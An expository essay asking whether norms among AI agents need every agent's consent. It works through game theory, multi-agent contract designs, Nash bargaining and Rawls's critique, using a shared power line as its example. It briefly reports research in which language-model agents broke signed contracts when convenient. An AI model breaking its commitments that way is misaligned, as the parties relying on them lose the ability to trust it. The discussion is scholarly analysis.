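# Do binding norms among AI agents need the consent of every agent whose cooperation is needed?

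## The question and the concepts it needs

A norm is a rule of conduct that the agents in a group follow and expect one another to follow. Examples among people include driving on one side of the road and paying one's share of a common bill. AI agents are programs that pursue goals on someone's behalf with some autonomy. They need norms when several of them act in the same environment, because each can help or hinder the others. Some norms come from the approval of every agent they cover, while others come from a vote, a subgroup, habit, or whoever runs the environment. Whether a norm can bind an agent that did not approve it is an old question in political philosophy. Among AI agents it is also a question for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The question is hardest when the other agents need the cooperation of the one that refuses.

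Suppose twenty houses share one local power line. An agent manages the electricity in each house, and each owner chose which company to buy it from. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a similar future grid, in which some home owners sell through an aggregator and others let their agents trade on the open market, although all the power runs over one connected network. On winter evenings the agents all draw at once and the line fails. A rule that every agent cut its draw between six and nine o'clock would help nineteen of the houses. The twentieth has a large battery, which its owner charges whenever the price dips, including in the evening, and its agent refuses the rule. The nineteen cannot simply go ahead without it, because on the coldest nights the line holds only if the battery feeds power in, and on any night the battery can overload the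 line by itself if it charges at full rate.

Whether the rule needs that agent's consent is four questions, which can have different answers. Can the norm arise without the agent's approval, as a proposal or a habit among the rest? Can the others put it in force as the rule for the whole line? Will the agents, including the refuser, keep it afterwards? And is it legitimate, meaning that the refuser has some reason to accept it besides fear of what happens if it doesn't? Arising, entering into force and lasting are stages in time, and researchers on software agents have long modelled them as a norm's life cycle (*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) lists such models from 2011 onwards). Legitimacy is separate, since a norm could pass through every stage because of fear alone.

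The answers differ in practice. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020), where MAS stands for multi-agent systems, counts a norm as having emerged once a set percentage of agents adopt it, so one refusal cannot stop a norm from arising. In the paper's proposed design, however, the agents that draft a norm must agree on it collectively, and an overseer called the "Oracle" must then approve it. A single drafter's refusal may therefore keep the norm from entering into force.

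### Consent, acquiescence and veto

Many writers include punishment in the definition of a norm. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a norm as a set of policies that comply with it, a test for deviations, and a set of punishment policies that take over when the test detects one. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account Darius and colleagues adopt, requires two expectations: that enough others follow the rule, and that others believe one should follow it and may sanction those who do not. If people don't expect sanctions, she calls the rule a convention rather than a norm. A wider definition that counts conventions as norms is better for a question about consent, because it leaves open whether punishment is what sustains a given norm.

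A norm is *binding* on an agent when breaking it is impossible or leaves the agent worse off than keeping it. A norm can therefore bind an agent that never agreed to it. For example, a rule backed by a large enough fine binds the battery agent whatever its owner thinks of the rule. Signing a rule does not make it binding if the agent can still profit by breaking it.

*Consent* is approval that an agent could have withheld without punishment. *Acquiescence* is compliance, or a signature, that an agent gives because refusal would bring punishment. The two look the same in a log of who signed what, because they differ in what would have happened if the agent had refused. Judging whether that outcome is a punishment requires a baseline. If the nineteen houses pool their spare power and give the refuser no share, the refuser is no worse off than before anyone proposed the rule, and a later signature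 could still count as consent. If they cut its connection until it signs, the signature is acquiescence. Some cases are harder to classify, for instance when the pool grows so large that no house can manage outside it. Approval in this sense requires no inner life, only that the agent, or the owner for whom it acts, has a real option to refuse.

The distinction affects whether a norm lasts as well as whether it is legitimate. An agent that gave in to a threat, and has no other reason to comply, will stop complying when the threat weakens. But not every sanction is a sign that something has gone wrong. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) is a survey that argued for making cooperation its own research field. In it, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues warn that successful cooperation often depends on coercion, such as punishment for socially useful ends, and that the two are hard to separate.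 An agent can also consent to a norm that carries sanctions, including sanctions against itself.

A *veto* is the power of a single agent to stop a norm from taking effect. Having a veto is different from being needed. If the houses' procedure calls for twenty signatures, even a house that uses almost no electricity has a veto, though the line would be fine without its cooperation. If the procedure calls for a majority, the battery agent has no veto, and the rule can take effect over its objection. Its cooperation is still needed, because the line will fail on a cold night if the battery stays idle.

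The *disagreement point* is what each agent gets if bargaining fails. It depends on whether the others then carry on as before or retaliate. An *outside option* is what an agent can secure alone, without a deal. For a house with solar panels and its own storage, that might mean disconnecting from the line. A house that is free to disconnect never has to accept less than its outside option, however badly the others behave. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) models cautious agents using the *maximin value*, which is the best result an agent can guarantee itself through its choice of action. Unlike an outside option, the maximin value applies to an agent that stays in the game, where the others' actions can still affect it.

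### Two ways of being needed

The others need an agent if, without its cooperation, the norm would fail or would no longer be worth keeping for them. This can happen in two ways, which match a distinction that Darius and colleagues take from Cristiano Castelfranchi, a theorist of social behaviour among artificial agents. He argues that agents in any shared environment meet dependence (they need others to reach their goals) and interference (they get in the way of one another's goals).

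An agent's contribution is indispensable when others depend on it, as when no other house can replace the battery on the coldest nights. Dependence networks are graphs that show whose goals depend on whose actions. *Contextual and Possibilistic Reasoning for Coalition Formation* (2020) uses them to study which agents might form coalitions, and takes power to mean the ability to fulfil a goal. An agent can also matter because it can interfere and ruin the others' work. *Transient Diversity in Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes interference caused by competition for resources, as when the battery takes up the line's whole capacity, from interference caused by a lack of coordination, in which agents undo each other's work.

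An indispensable agent loses its leverage when the others find a substitute, such as a second battery, and a disruptive agent loses it when they can shut it out, for example with a breaker that caps what any one house can draw. The battery house is harder to deal with because it is both indispensable and disruptive, so cutting it off would protect the line on mild evenings but make it fail on cold ones. An agent that merely withholds its help leaves the others where they would have been without the norm, whereas one that disrupts can make them worse off than that. If it can do so with little harm to itself, it may obtain better terms, which is called a threat advantage.

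### A game that needs enforcement and a game that hardly does

How much a refusal matters depends on what the refuser gains by it. Suppose that on one evening two of the houses, A and B, can each hold back or draw freely. The numbers below are Dafoe and colleagues' payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma. In a social dilemma, each agent does better by not cooperating, although all would do better if all cooperated. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

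| | B holds back | B draws freely |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| A draws freely | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by holding back and 1.5 by drawing freely. If B draws freely, A gets −0.5 by holding back and 0 by drawing freely. So A draws freely in either case, B reasons the same way, and both end with 0 when they could have had 1. Both drawing freely is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of actions from which no agent can gain by changing its own action alone, but both holding back is not.

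In the second game, the two agents must exchange forecasts of their demand and can write them in either of two formats. Stastny and colleagues call a game with these payoffs Pure Coordination.

| | B uses format X | B uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses format X | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A uses format Y | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game has two equilibria in which the agents' choices match, and neither agent prefers one to the other. Their only difficulty is settling on the same one. Once both expect format X, an agent that switches to Y reduces its payoff from 1 to 0.

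Tennenholtz calls a restriction on the agents' actions a social law. For a law to be stable, he requires, among other things, that no forbidden action guarantee an agent more than the permitted ones do, so long as the other agent obeys. "Both use format X" passes this test, because the forbidden format yields 0 and format X yields 1. "Both hold back" fails, because drawing freely yields 1.5 and holding back yields 1. No other law for the first table would do better, because the only way to guarantee both agents a payoff of 1 is to forbid both of them to draw freely. A norm in the social dilemma therefore needs support beyond the payoffs in the table, while a norm in the coordination game needs hardly more than shared expectations. An agent that refuses to comply in the coordination game hurts itself as well as the other agent, whereas in the dilemma it gains for as long as the others comply.

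An experiment suggests that the dilemma is real for AI agents. According to Darius and colleagues, Piatti and colleagues had fifteen language models manage a shared resource in simulation. Only the most advanced models achieved even partial sustainability, and the highest survival rate was below 54%. Those models date from about 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

### Where binding force comes from

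A norm's binding force comes from the agents' own interest, a commitment, or an outside enforcer. The social dilemma above can illustrate all three.

Self-interest can be enough to sustain a norm when the agents meet repeatedly. Suppose one breach ends all restraint for good, and let γ be the probability, after each evening, that the two agents will face each other again. Keeping the norm is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), while breaking it brings 1.5 once and 0 ever after. An agent therefore does at least as well by keeping the norm if γ is at least one third. This doesn't require anyone's approval, but each agent must expect the other to react to a breach.

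A *commitment* is a step that fixes an agent's later behaviour in a way others can verify. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" commitment devices, which change an agent's incentives, from "hard" ones, which remove some of its options. They also point out that a conditional commitment solves the Prisoner's Dilemma. If A binds itself to hold back if and only if B does, B can get only 1 (both hold back) or 0 (both draw freely), so B holds back. A does not need B's permission to make this commitment. By the baseline test, B's compliance is not mere acquiescence, because refusing would leave B with the 0 it would have had anyway. It would be mere acquiescence if A had committed itself to damaging B's equipment unless B complied. Other devices, such as contracts, take effect only when several parties agree to them.

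An *outside enforcer* changes the agents' payoffs. Suppose the line operator fines every agent that draws freely. Any fine above 0.5 then makes holding back the better choice whatever the other agent does. If the other agent holds back, holding back yields 1, which is more than 1.5 minus the fine. If the other agent draws freely, holding back yields −0.5, which is more than 0 minus the fine. This is true whether or not the agents approve of the fine, but the enforcer must be able to detect a breach and impose the penalty, which is less certain when the offender is the house whose battery keeps the line up.

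### From traffic laws for robots to agents with different owners

Research on multi-agent systems took up norms because of a practical problem of this kind. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) had in mind a plan to put about a hundred mobile robots into a building at Stanford, where members of the department would each program their own. Robots can block one another's paths, and it may take two of them to lift an object. One programmer could not be expected to control them all, and if the robots had to negotiate each encounter or appeal to a central arbiter, they might have little time for anything else. A social law such as "keep to the right" prevents most of these encounters.

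Such laws can vary greatly in how much freedom they leave. For robots without sensors on a square grid, Shoham and Tennenholtz give a law that sends every robot along one fixed, snaking route through all the points. It rules out collisions, but on a grid of 100 by 100 a robot may need nearly 10,000 moves to reach a neighbouring point. A more elaborate law, for robots that can sense their immediate surroundings, uses one-way lanes and priority rules at junctions, and lets robots plan near-optimal paths. Both guarantees require all programmers to obey the law, because a single robot that drives against the traffic can void them.

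Tennenholtz took up that condition three years later. He noted that work on social laws had assumed obedience, but that some laws may be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer. The subject had a name by 2005, when a British artificial intelligence convention held a symposium on it, with proceedings published as AISB's *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. Norms were then typically formal statements that a machine could check, such as that an agent entering a park must pay a fee. For agents built on language models, as *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes, a norm is more often a sentence in ordinary language, such as an instruction to respect users' privacy. An agent can breach such a norm, so its binding force has to come from the agent's training or the incentives around it.

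Whether consent matters in practice depends on who owns the agents. If one company runs every agent on the line, it can reprogram the one that refuses. Dafoe and colleagues call coordination between an agent and the person it serves a "vertical" problem, and coordination among several such people, each with preferences that count, a "horizontal" one. Solving the vertical problem does not remove the horizontal one, because an agent that faithfully serves the battery's owner will refuse the evening rule on that owner's behalf.

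An agent can also refuse without wanting to exploit anyone. Stastny and colleagues consider companies that train their agents separately and deploy them without coordinating, so the agents may have incompatible ideas of a fair rule. In one of their games, the agents can settle on an outcome worth 4 to one and 1 to the other, or on an outcome worth 2 to each. An agent trained to maximise the total will insist on the first, and one trained to maximise the smaller share will insist on the second. If neither gives way, both get 0.

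## Contracts that any agent can veto

When every agent has a veto, one refusal can block a norm that would help all the others. Payments make such refusals less likely. In the standoff between the 4-and-1 outcome and the 2-and-2 outcome, the agent that gets 4 could pay the other 1.5, leaving each with 2.5. The total would still be 5, the largest available, and the smaller share would be more than 2, so an agent trained on either measure could approve. Such a payment could be set by a *contract*, an agreed rule that moves payoffs or resources between agents according to what they do.

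*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) has the clearest design in which every agent must approve. It was presented in 2023 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, with "Get It in Writing" added to the title. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Each agent in the paper is trained to maximize only its own reward.

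The design adds a round of negotiation before an existing game. One agent, chosen in advance, proposes a contract that specifies how much reward each agent gains or loses for every situation and every combination of actions. If agent *i* would ordinarily earn *r*ᵢ, under the contract it earns *r*ᵢ + θᵢ, where θᵢ is its gain or loss. The θs of all the agents must sum to zero, so a contract can move reward between agents but cannot create any. If all the agents accept the contract, they play the game with these transfers in force, and none can withdraw. If even one rejects it, they all play the original game without transfers.

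A refusal therefore costs an agent nothing compared with its position before the proposal, and by the baseline test an acceptance counts as consent.

### A fine that both agents sign

The first example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with losses in place of gains. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

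Defecting is better for each agent whatever the other does, so both defect and get −2. Suppose A proposes that any agent that defects must pay the other 1.5. If only A defects, A gets 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 and B gets −3 + 1.5 = −1.5. If both defect, the two fines cancel out.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| A defects | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Under the contract, an agent does better by cooperating whatever the other agent does. It gets −1 instead of −1.5 against a cooperator, and −1.5 instead of −2 against a defector. Both therefore cooperate, and neither is fined. B signs because it gets −1 with the contract and −2 without it, and A proposed the contract for the same reason. Any fine above 1 would have the same effect.

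This penalty binds B only because B accepted it, whereas an operator could fine B without its consent. B accepted the penalty because it also restrains A.

### Why no gain goes to waste

The main theorem concerns the *subgame-perfect equilibria* of the game with negotiation. A subgame is the rest of a game from some point onwards, such as everything after a particular proposal. A combination of strategies is subgame-perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the agents never reach. This rules out empty threats. For example, B might announce that it will reject any contract that gives it less than half of the gain. But if A offers less and only B's answer can still affect the outcome, rejecting the offer would just leave B worse off. B would therefore accept, so the announcement cannot influence A.

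Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the space of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises total welfare (the sum of the agents' rewards). The theorem covers all games in which the agents can fully observe the situation.

The proof starts with what the proposer can gain. Let *W* be the highest total payoff the agents could achieve, and let *v*ⱼ be the payoff agent *j* expects from the original game if someone refuses. The proposer can write a contract that fines any departure from the behaviour that yields *W* by more than the offender could gain. It can then add fixed payments that bring every other agent's expected payoff to exactly *v*ⱼ. The others have no reason to refuse, and the proposer keeps *W* minus the sum of their *v*ⱼ.

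No contract could give the proposer more, because the total cannot exceed *W* and no other agent will accept less than its *v*ⱼ. If an equilibrium produced a total of only *W* − 3, the proposer could switch to a contract that achieves *W*, leave every other agent as well off as before, and keep the extra 3. So no equilibrium can produce less than *W*, because the proposer would always gain by changing its proposal.

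An agent offered exactly *v*ⱼ is indifferent between accepting and refusing, but in equilibrium it must accept. If it refused, the proposer would want to add a tiny amount to the offer. The proposer could always halve that amount and still have the offer accepted, so it would have no best offer.

The argument also assumes that each agent answers as if its own answer were decisive. This is a safe assumption if the agents answer one after another. If several answer at once, each may expect another to refuse. Its own answer would then make no difference, so general refusal can be an equilibrium.

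### The proposer keeps the gain

The veto guarantees each agent at least the value it would have had without a contract, and the theorem implies that an agent that cannot propose gets no more than that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the fine of 1.5 shares the gain equally, but A could do better by proposing a contract that requires B to transfer 1 to A whenever both cooperate and imposes a fine of 3 on any agent that defects alone. Both would still cooperate, leaving A with −1 + 1 = 0 and B with −1 − 1 = −2, the same as B would get by refusing. A therefore takes the whole gain of 2, even though B has a veto and its cooperation is needed.

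The same holds on the power line. Suppose the evening rule is worth 2 a night to each of the nineteen ordinary houses and costs the battery house 5, for a total gain of 38 − 5 = 33. If one of the nineteen proposes, it can collect 2 from each of the other eighteen, pay the battery house 5, and come out 33 ahead, counting its own benefit of 2. If the battery house proposes, it can collect 2 from all nineteen and come out 33 ahead after its cost of 5. The rule and everyone's behaviour are the same in both cases. An agent that can only accept or reject a proposal cannot ask for more, so being needed does not by itself give it a share of the gain.

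All this assumes that agents maximise their own payoff and have no standards of fairness. An agent trained to insist on equal shares, like some that Stastny and colleagues studied, might reject A's harsher contract even though it gains nothing by refusing. If A knew this, it would have to offer more.

Letting several agents propose contracts can destroy the guarantee of efficiency, though it might seem fairer, and Christoffersen and colleagues give a counterexample. This can happen, for instance, when A and B each name a contract at the same moment and a contract takes effect only if both name the same one. If each names the contract that gives it the whole gain, the two don't match and both get −2. An agent that switched to the other's contract would still get −2, so neither can improve its result alone, and the failure is an equilibrium. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain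 cooperation among language models, avoids such clashes by letting every model propose a contract and choosing one by vote.

### Paying an agent to get out of the way

The fine in the Prisoner's Dilemma helps both agents, so neither needs compensation. But many useful rules hurt some of the agents they cover, as in Emergency Merge, an experiment by Christoffersen and colleagues. Several cars approach a lane merge with an ambulance behind them. Every delay hurts the ambulance far more than it hurts a car, but a selfish car has no reason to let the ambulance pass.

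Suppose three cars can give way to an ambulance. Each second of delay is a loss of 1 for a car and 100 for the ambulance, and giving way would delay each car by two seconds and save the ambulance five. A rule that cars must give way would raise total welfare by 500 − 6 = 494, but if each car had a veto, each would use it, because the rule would leave it 2 worse off. If the ambulance paid each car 2 for giving way, the cars would lose nothing and the ambulance would be 494 better off. If it paid each car 3, each car would gain 1 and the ambulance would gain 491.

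Payment thus makes a rule that some agents would block acceptable to all, provided the winners gain more than the losers lose. But it also rewards agents for being in the way. If one of the cars could make the proposal, it could demand 500 from the ambulance, pass 2 to each of the other cars, and come out 494 ahead for a two-second delay. The ambulance would have consented in the sense used here, since refusing would leave it stuck in the same traffic as before. Few people would call that price fair, and traffic law does not give drivers the right to charge an ambulance for letting it through.

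### What the experiments tested

Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and Emergency Merge, the experiments covered three games in which a group shares a resource. For the contracts in all of them, the agents chose only the size of a payment for one type of behaviour, rather than a payment for every possible combination of actions.

| Game | Why selfish agents do badly | What the contract does |
|---|---|---|
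| Public Goods | Contributions benefit all, but each agent saves by giving less | Penalises agents for what they hold back |
| Harvest | Apples regrow only near other apples, and agents strip the orchard | Fines agents that pick where apples are sparse |
| Cleanup | Apples grow only if someone leaves them to clean a river | Makes the others pay the agent that cleans |

The researchers compared contracting with three alternatives in groups of two, four and eight agents. In separate training, each agent pursued its own reward. In joint training, a single controller chose every agent's actions to maximise the total reward. In gifting, an agent could give some of its reward to another, but without conditions. Agents with contracts generally earned more in total than agents that trained separately or could only give gifts. Gifts and contracts both move reward between agents, but only a contract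 makes the payment depend on what the recipient does, so comparing them helps show whether that condition matters.

Joint training may not set an upper limit on performance in practice, even though it doesn't have to deal with self-interest, because the number of joint actions a single controller must search grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of eight agents has five possible actions, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations in every situation.

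Because of the same growth, the experiments tested only part of what the theorem covers. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) points out that a contract over individual actions has to specify transfers for all joint actions in all states. The theorem lets the proposer choose any such contract, while the agents in the experiments chose from a small subset that the researchers had designed. The experiments therefore show that self-interested learners can use a sensible contract once they have one, but they are weaker evidence that such agents would find one on their own.

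*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the work, proves that richer contract spaces lead to higher welfare, even when agents observe only part of the situation. But a richer space is also harder to explore. An agent that still acts almost at random under a contract gets little out of it, and may learn to refuse contracts before it has learned to benefit from them. The paper addresses this with a training method called MOCA, which first gives the agents practice under many different contracts.

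A later test by other researchers suggests that the remedy depends on the choice of contracts. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) ran MOCA on a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as in the first table above. The agents ended in mutual defection after a few rounds of training. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a specially chosen contract space and hand-crafted rules, without which MOCA found no contract that all agents would accept. MOCA competes with their own method, so they had little reason to tune it, but the game is very simple.

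### Agreement without payments

Zhu and colleagues' method keeps the universal veto but drops the payments. At each step, every agent announces what it plans to do, sees the others' plans, and then decides whether to commit. If all commit, they must carry out their plans; otherwise, each acts freely. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent that refuses to commit cannot expect the other to cooperate. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, so the researchers added a training penalty for agents whose proposals would leave anyone worse off than if all acted freely. Their agents then learned to cooperate.

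Without payments, an agent that loses from a plan needs some other compensation. One of the games in the paper gives both agents 0 if they choose the same action. If they choose different actions, one gets 2 and the other gets −1. The agents won't both approve a single-step plan to choose different actions, because one of them would lose. When they could commit to several steps at once, they learned to take turns, so that each gained 1 over every two steps. Taking turns can thus replace payments, as long as the agent that benefits first cannot back out when its turn comes to lose.

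Zhu and colleagues found that the rate of agreement under a universal veto stayed above 0.99 in a public goods game with two, three, five and ten agents, even though each additional agent was another that could refuse. But the agents all had the same options and all stood to gain from contributing. None of them was like the battery house, which loses under the rule and could hold out for a better price.

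### A veto over the whole deal or only its next step

The guarantee that no agent ends up worse off depends on what exactly a refusal cancels. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, compare several possibilities. One of their examples is this game:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

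Without payments, both agents play A and each gets 0. If both played B, the total would be 7, but agent 2 would lose 3. When agents can commit to payments without the others' consent, agent 1 needs to pay agent 2 only 1 to make "both play B" stable. Agent 2 then gets −2, which is 2 less than it would get without payments, but it can't do better by switching to A as long as agent 1 plays B. If instead only agent 1 could propose payments and agent 2 could veto them, agent 1 would have to pay 3, leaving agent 1 with 7 and agent 2 with 0.

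Geffner and colleagues then consider a *rollback* vote, in which one refusal cancels every pledged payment. Under this rule, agent 2 can get a real share of the gain. In one equilibrium, agent 1 pledges 6 if both play B, both approve, and they end with 4 and 3. If agent 1 pledges less, both vote to cancel. This refusal is credible because one vote is enough to cancel, so neither agent can change the result by switching its own vote. Other divisions are possible in the same way. The proposer's advantage thus depends on the procedure, including whether agents answer in turn or at once.

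The authors regard rollback as unrealistic in most settings because it lets agents nullify one another's binding contracts. Their protocol instead divides the deal into small steps. In each round, agents may pledge payments up to a fixed cap, and they continue to the next round only if all agree. A refusal stops new pledges but leaves earlier ones in force. In the example, the cap is 1 and agent 1 pledges 1 in each of six rounds, which changes the payoffs when both play B from 10 and −3 to 4 and 3. If either agent departs from this schedule, the other ends the process and both play A for a payoff of 0. One round of pledges is too small to make playing A unstable, so the agents can always fall back on it.

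Geffner and colleagues prove that, if the cap is small enough, such a protocol can achieve any division of the maximum total payoff that leaves every agent better off than a given equilibrium of the original game. That equilibrium must survive small changes in the payoffs, as most equilibria do. The theorem on formal contracts guarantees that every equilibrium is efficient, while this one guarantees only that an efficient equilibrium exists for each such division. The agents still have to settle on one of these equilibria, and Geffner and colleagues suggest a default such as equal shares.

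Their protocol can also fail, leaving an agent worse off than before. In another of their games, two agents get 5 each in the original equilibrium and could get 6 each by cooperating. The equilibrium is fragile because agent 1 does equally well by a different action. Agent 1 can eliminate it by pledging a tiny payment to agent 2 for one outcome and pledging to destroy a tiny part of its own payoff in another. Agent 1 then ends the process, and the only remaining equilibrium gives it at least 9 and agent 2 about 2. A veto over the whole deal would have let agent 2 keep its 5, but the right to refuse the next step doesn't help once the first step has eliminated the original equilibrium.

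### What a contract needs from its surroundings

A contract can attach payments only to behaviour that someone can observe. On the power line, a meter shows how much each house draws, so a fine for drawing too much is easy to apply. A contract that makes the battery house help on cold nights is harder to write, because when the battery delivers nothing, the meter cannot show whether the battery was empty or its agent was saving the charge.

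Payments must also be worth about as much to the agent that receives them as to the one that makes them. In a simulation this is always true, because a transfer subtracts a number from one agent's reward and adds it to another's. *CoopEval* notes that such transfers are often not viable, for instance when someone gives up an item of sentimental value that is worth much less to the recipient. Geffner and colleagues show that if agents can destroy some of their own payoff but cannot pass it on, they can still reach any outcome that is better for all of them than the original equilibrium. But the outcome with the highest total payoff may leave an agent worse off than in that equilibrium, and the others then cannot pay that agent to agree.

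Finally, a contract's penalties have to be enforced. In the experiments with formal contracts, the simulation itself transferred the reward, so an agent that had signed could not evade a fine. Agents outside a simulation may be able to. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language-model agents broke their contracts when it was convenient, and concluded that compliance will require real institutional incentives. *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that a language-model agent often exists for only one task, so there may be no agent left to punish later. That paper relies on limits built into the system, which automatically terminate an agent that violates its contract. Another solution would be to take a deposit from the owner, who is still there after the agent has gone.

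A perfectly enforced contract can still fail the customer who approved it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could satisfy every clause and deliver a useless trip. The more strictly a system enforces the approved wording, the less it matters what the customer meant.

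The design also relies on the original game staying the same. Suppose the battery house makes the proposal, and the other nineteen houses expect it to overload the line on purpose if they refuse, leaving each of them 1 worse off than on an ordinary bad evening. The battery house can then charge each house 3 instead of 2, and collect 57 instead of 38. All nineteen may still sign, but they would be acquiescing, because refusing would now leave them worse off than they were before the proposal.

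## Bargaining under threat

When the nineteen houses pay the battery house not to overload the line, their signatures show only that they prefer the terms to the punishment. Bargaining theory offers a way to calculate how much the side that gives in to such a threat loses. The theory below assumes that both sides bargain with equal skill, which separates the effect of a threat from the advantage of making the proposal.

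### Nash's two theories

The mathematician John Nash began with a case that leaves no room for threats. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way, and assumed that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. The worst that either can do is refuse. Let *a* and *b* be the payoffs of A and B under a deal, and *a*₀ and *b*₀ their payoffs at the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the deal that maximises

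(*a* − *a*₀) × (*b* − *b*₀)

among the deals that leave neither side worse off than disagreement.

Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who own nine objects between them and have no money. In the solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's values for the objects, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 14 × 4 = 56. With money, Bill and Jack would not have to choose between a higher total and a higher product. If the values were sums of money, Bill could keep the ball and pay Jack 5, and each would gain 9.

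Nash derived the product from four conditions that are easier to accept than the product itself. The solution should be *efficient*, so that no other deal is better for both sides. It should be *symmetric*, giving both sides the same when their situations are the same. It should be *independent* of deals nobody would have chosen, so that removing them changes nothing. It also should not depend on the units in which each side measures its payoff. To see why these conditions lead to the product, set both disagreement payoffs to zero and choose the units so that the deal with the highest product is (1, 1). No available deal can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between that deal and (1, 1) could give a product above 1, the highest available. All the deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set bounded by the line on which payoffs add up to 2. Efficiency and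 symmetry select (1, 1) from the larger set, and independence makes it the solution for the original deals too.

If the two sides can transfer payoff to each other, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the gain from agreeing. With *M* as the largest total they can reach together, A gets

*a* = *a*₀ + (*M* − *a*₀ − *b*₀)/2 = (*M* + *a*₀ − *b*₀)/2

and B gets the rest. Only the difference between the disagreement payoffs affects the split. A therefore gains as much from lowering B's disagreement payoff by 1 as from raising its own by 1. Under the assumption of 1950 it has no way of doing the former.

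Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations where threats can play a role. Each side first threatens what it will do if they reach no agreement, and the two threats determine the disagreement point. Each side then demands a payoff. If the demands are compatible, both get what they demanded. Otherwise, both must carry out their threats. An early version of the paper, which Nash (1950) wrote for the RAND Corporation, already describes how to derive the solution in two ways, from axioms and from a model of the negotiation.

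### What the power to jam is worth

Suppose A and B both need the same radio channel for their jobs. Each can work, or it can jam the channel. A has the stronger transmitter, so its jamming does far more damage than B's. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B works | B jams |
|---|---|---|
| A works | 5, 5 | 4, 2 |
| A jams | 3, −3 | 2, −5 |

Each agent does better by working, whatever the other does. If neither can threaten, both work and get 5. That is the largest total available, so they have nothing to bargain over.

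Suppose A and B each commit to a threat in advance. By the formula above, A wants to maximize *a*₀ − *b*₀, and B wants to minimize it.

| *a*₀ − *b*₀ | B works | B jams |
|---|---|---|
| A works | 0 | 2 |
| A jams | 6 | 7 |

A does better by threatening to jam, whatever B does. B does better by working, whatever A does, because jamming lowers its own payoff more than A's. The threat point is therefore (3, −3), so A's share is (10 + 6)/2 = 8 and B's is 2. In practice both would work, and B would give A 3 of its 5.

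Measured from the threat point, the bargain looks even-handed, because each side gains 5 by agreeing. But B is 3 worse off than it would be if A could not threaten, and A is 3 better off. A's gain of 3 is its *threat advantage*, which equals half the difference between the harm that carrying out the threat would do to B (8) and to A (2). The agents produce 10 whether or not A can threaten, so the threat only moves payoff from B to A.

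A's threat is weak because, once B has refused, A would lose 2 by punishing it and gain nothing. B could ignore the threat, just as A could ignore B's announcement in the negotiation over contracts that it would reject a low offer. Nash's 1953 theory rules this out by assuming that agents must carry out their threats. The split of 8 to 2 therefore requires A to have some way of binding itself, such as a jammer that starts automatically unless B pays. If A can't bind itself, the jammer may be worth nothing to it.

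### A trumpeter's advantage

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite brought this kind of reasoning into ethics in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, a lecture published in 1955. In his example, Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet in adjoining flats with thin walls, and they have only the same hour free each evening. Each would most like to play alone and, failing that, to let the other play alone. The worst outcome for Luke is both playing at once, and for Matthew it is silence. Using his own method rather than Nash's, Braithwaite proposed that Matthew should play on 26 evenings out of every 43 and Luke on 17.

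Matthew gets more evenings because failing to agree would hurt him less. If both play whenever they like, Luke gets the outcome he likes least, while Matthew avoids his own worst outcome. Braithwaite presented the division as fair, one that a neutral adviser could recommend to both men.

John Rawls rejected this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He changed the example so that Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who does care whether Matthew drums. Rawls argued that Braithwaite's reasoning would then make it fair for Matthew to drum as often as he likes. He concluded that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. In his view, bargaining theory lacks a morally acceptable starting point, and no formula for dividing the gains can make up for that. In his own starting point, the parties choose principles without knowing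 who they will be. Rawls thought such a chooser should care most about the worse outcome. An agent that did so, not knowing whether it would be A or B, would prefer 5 and 5 to 8 and 2.

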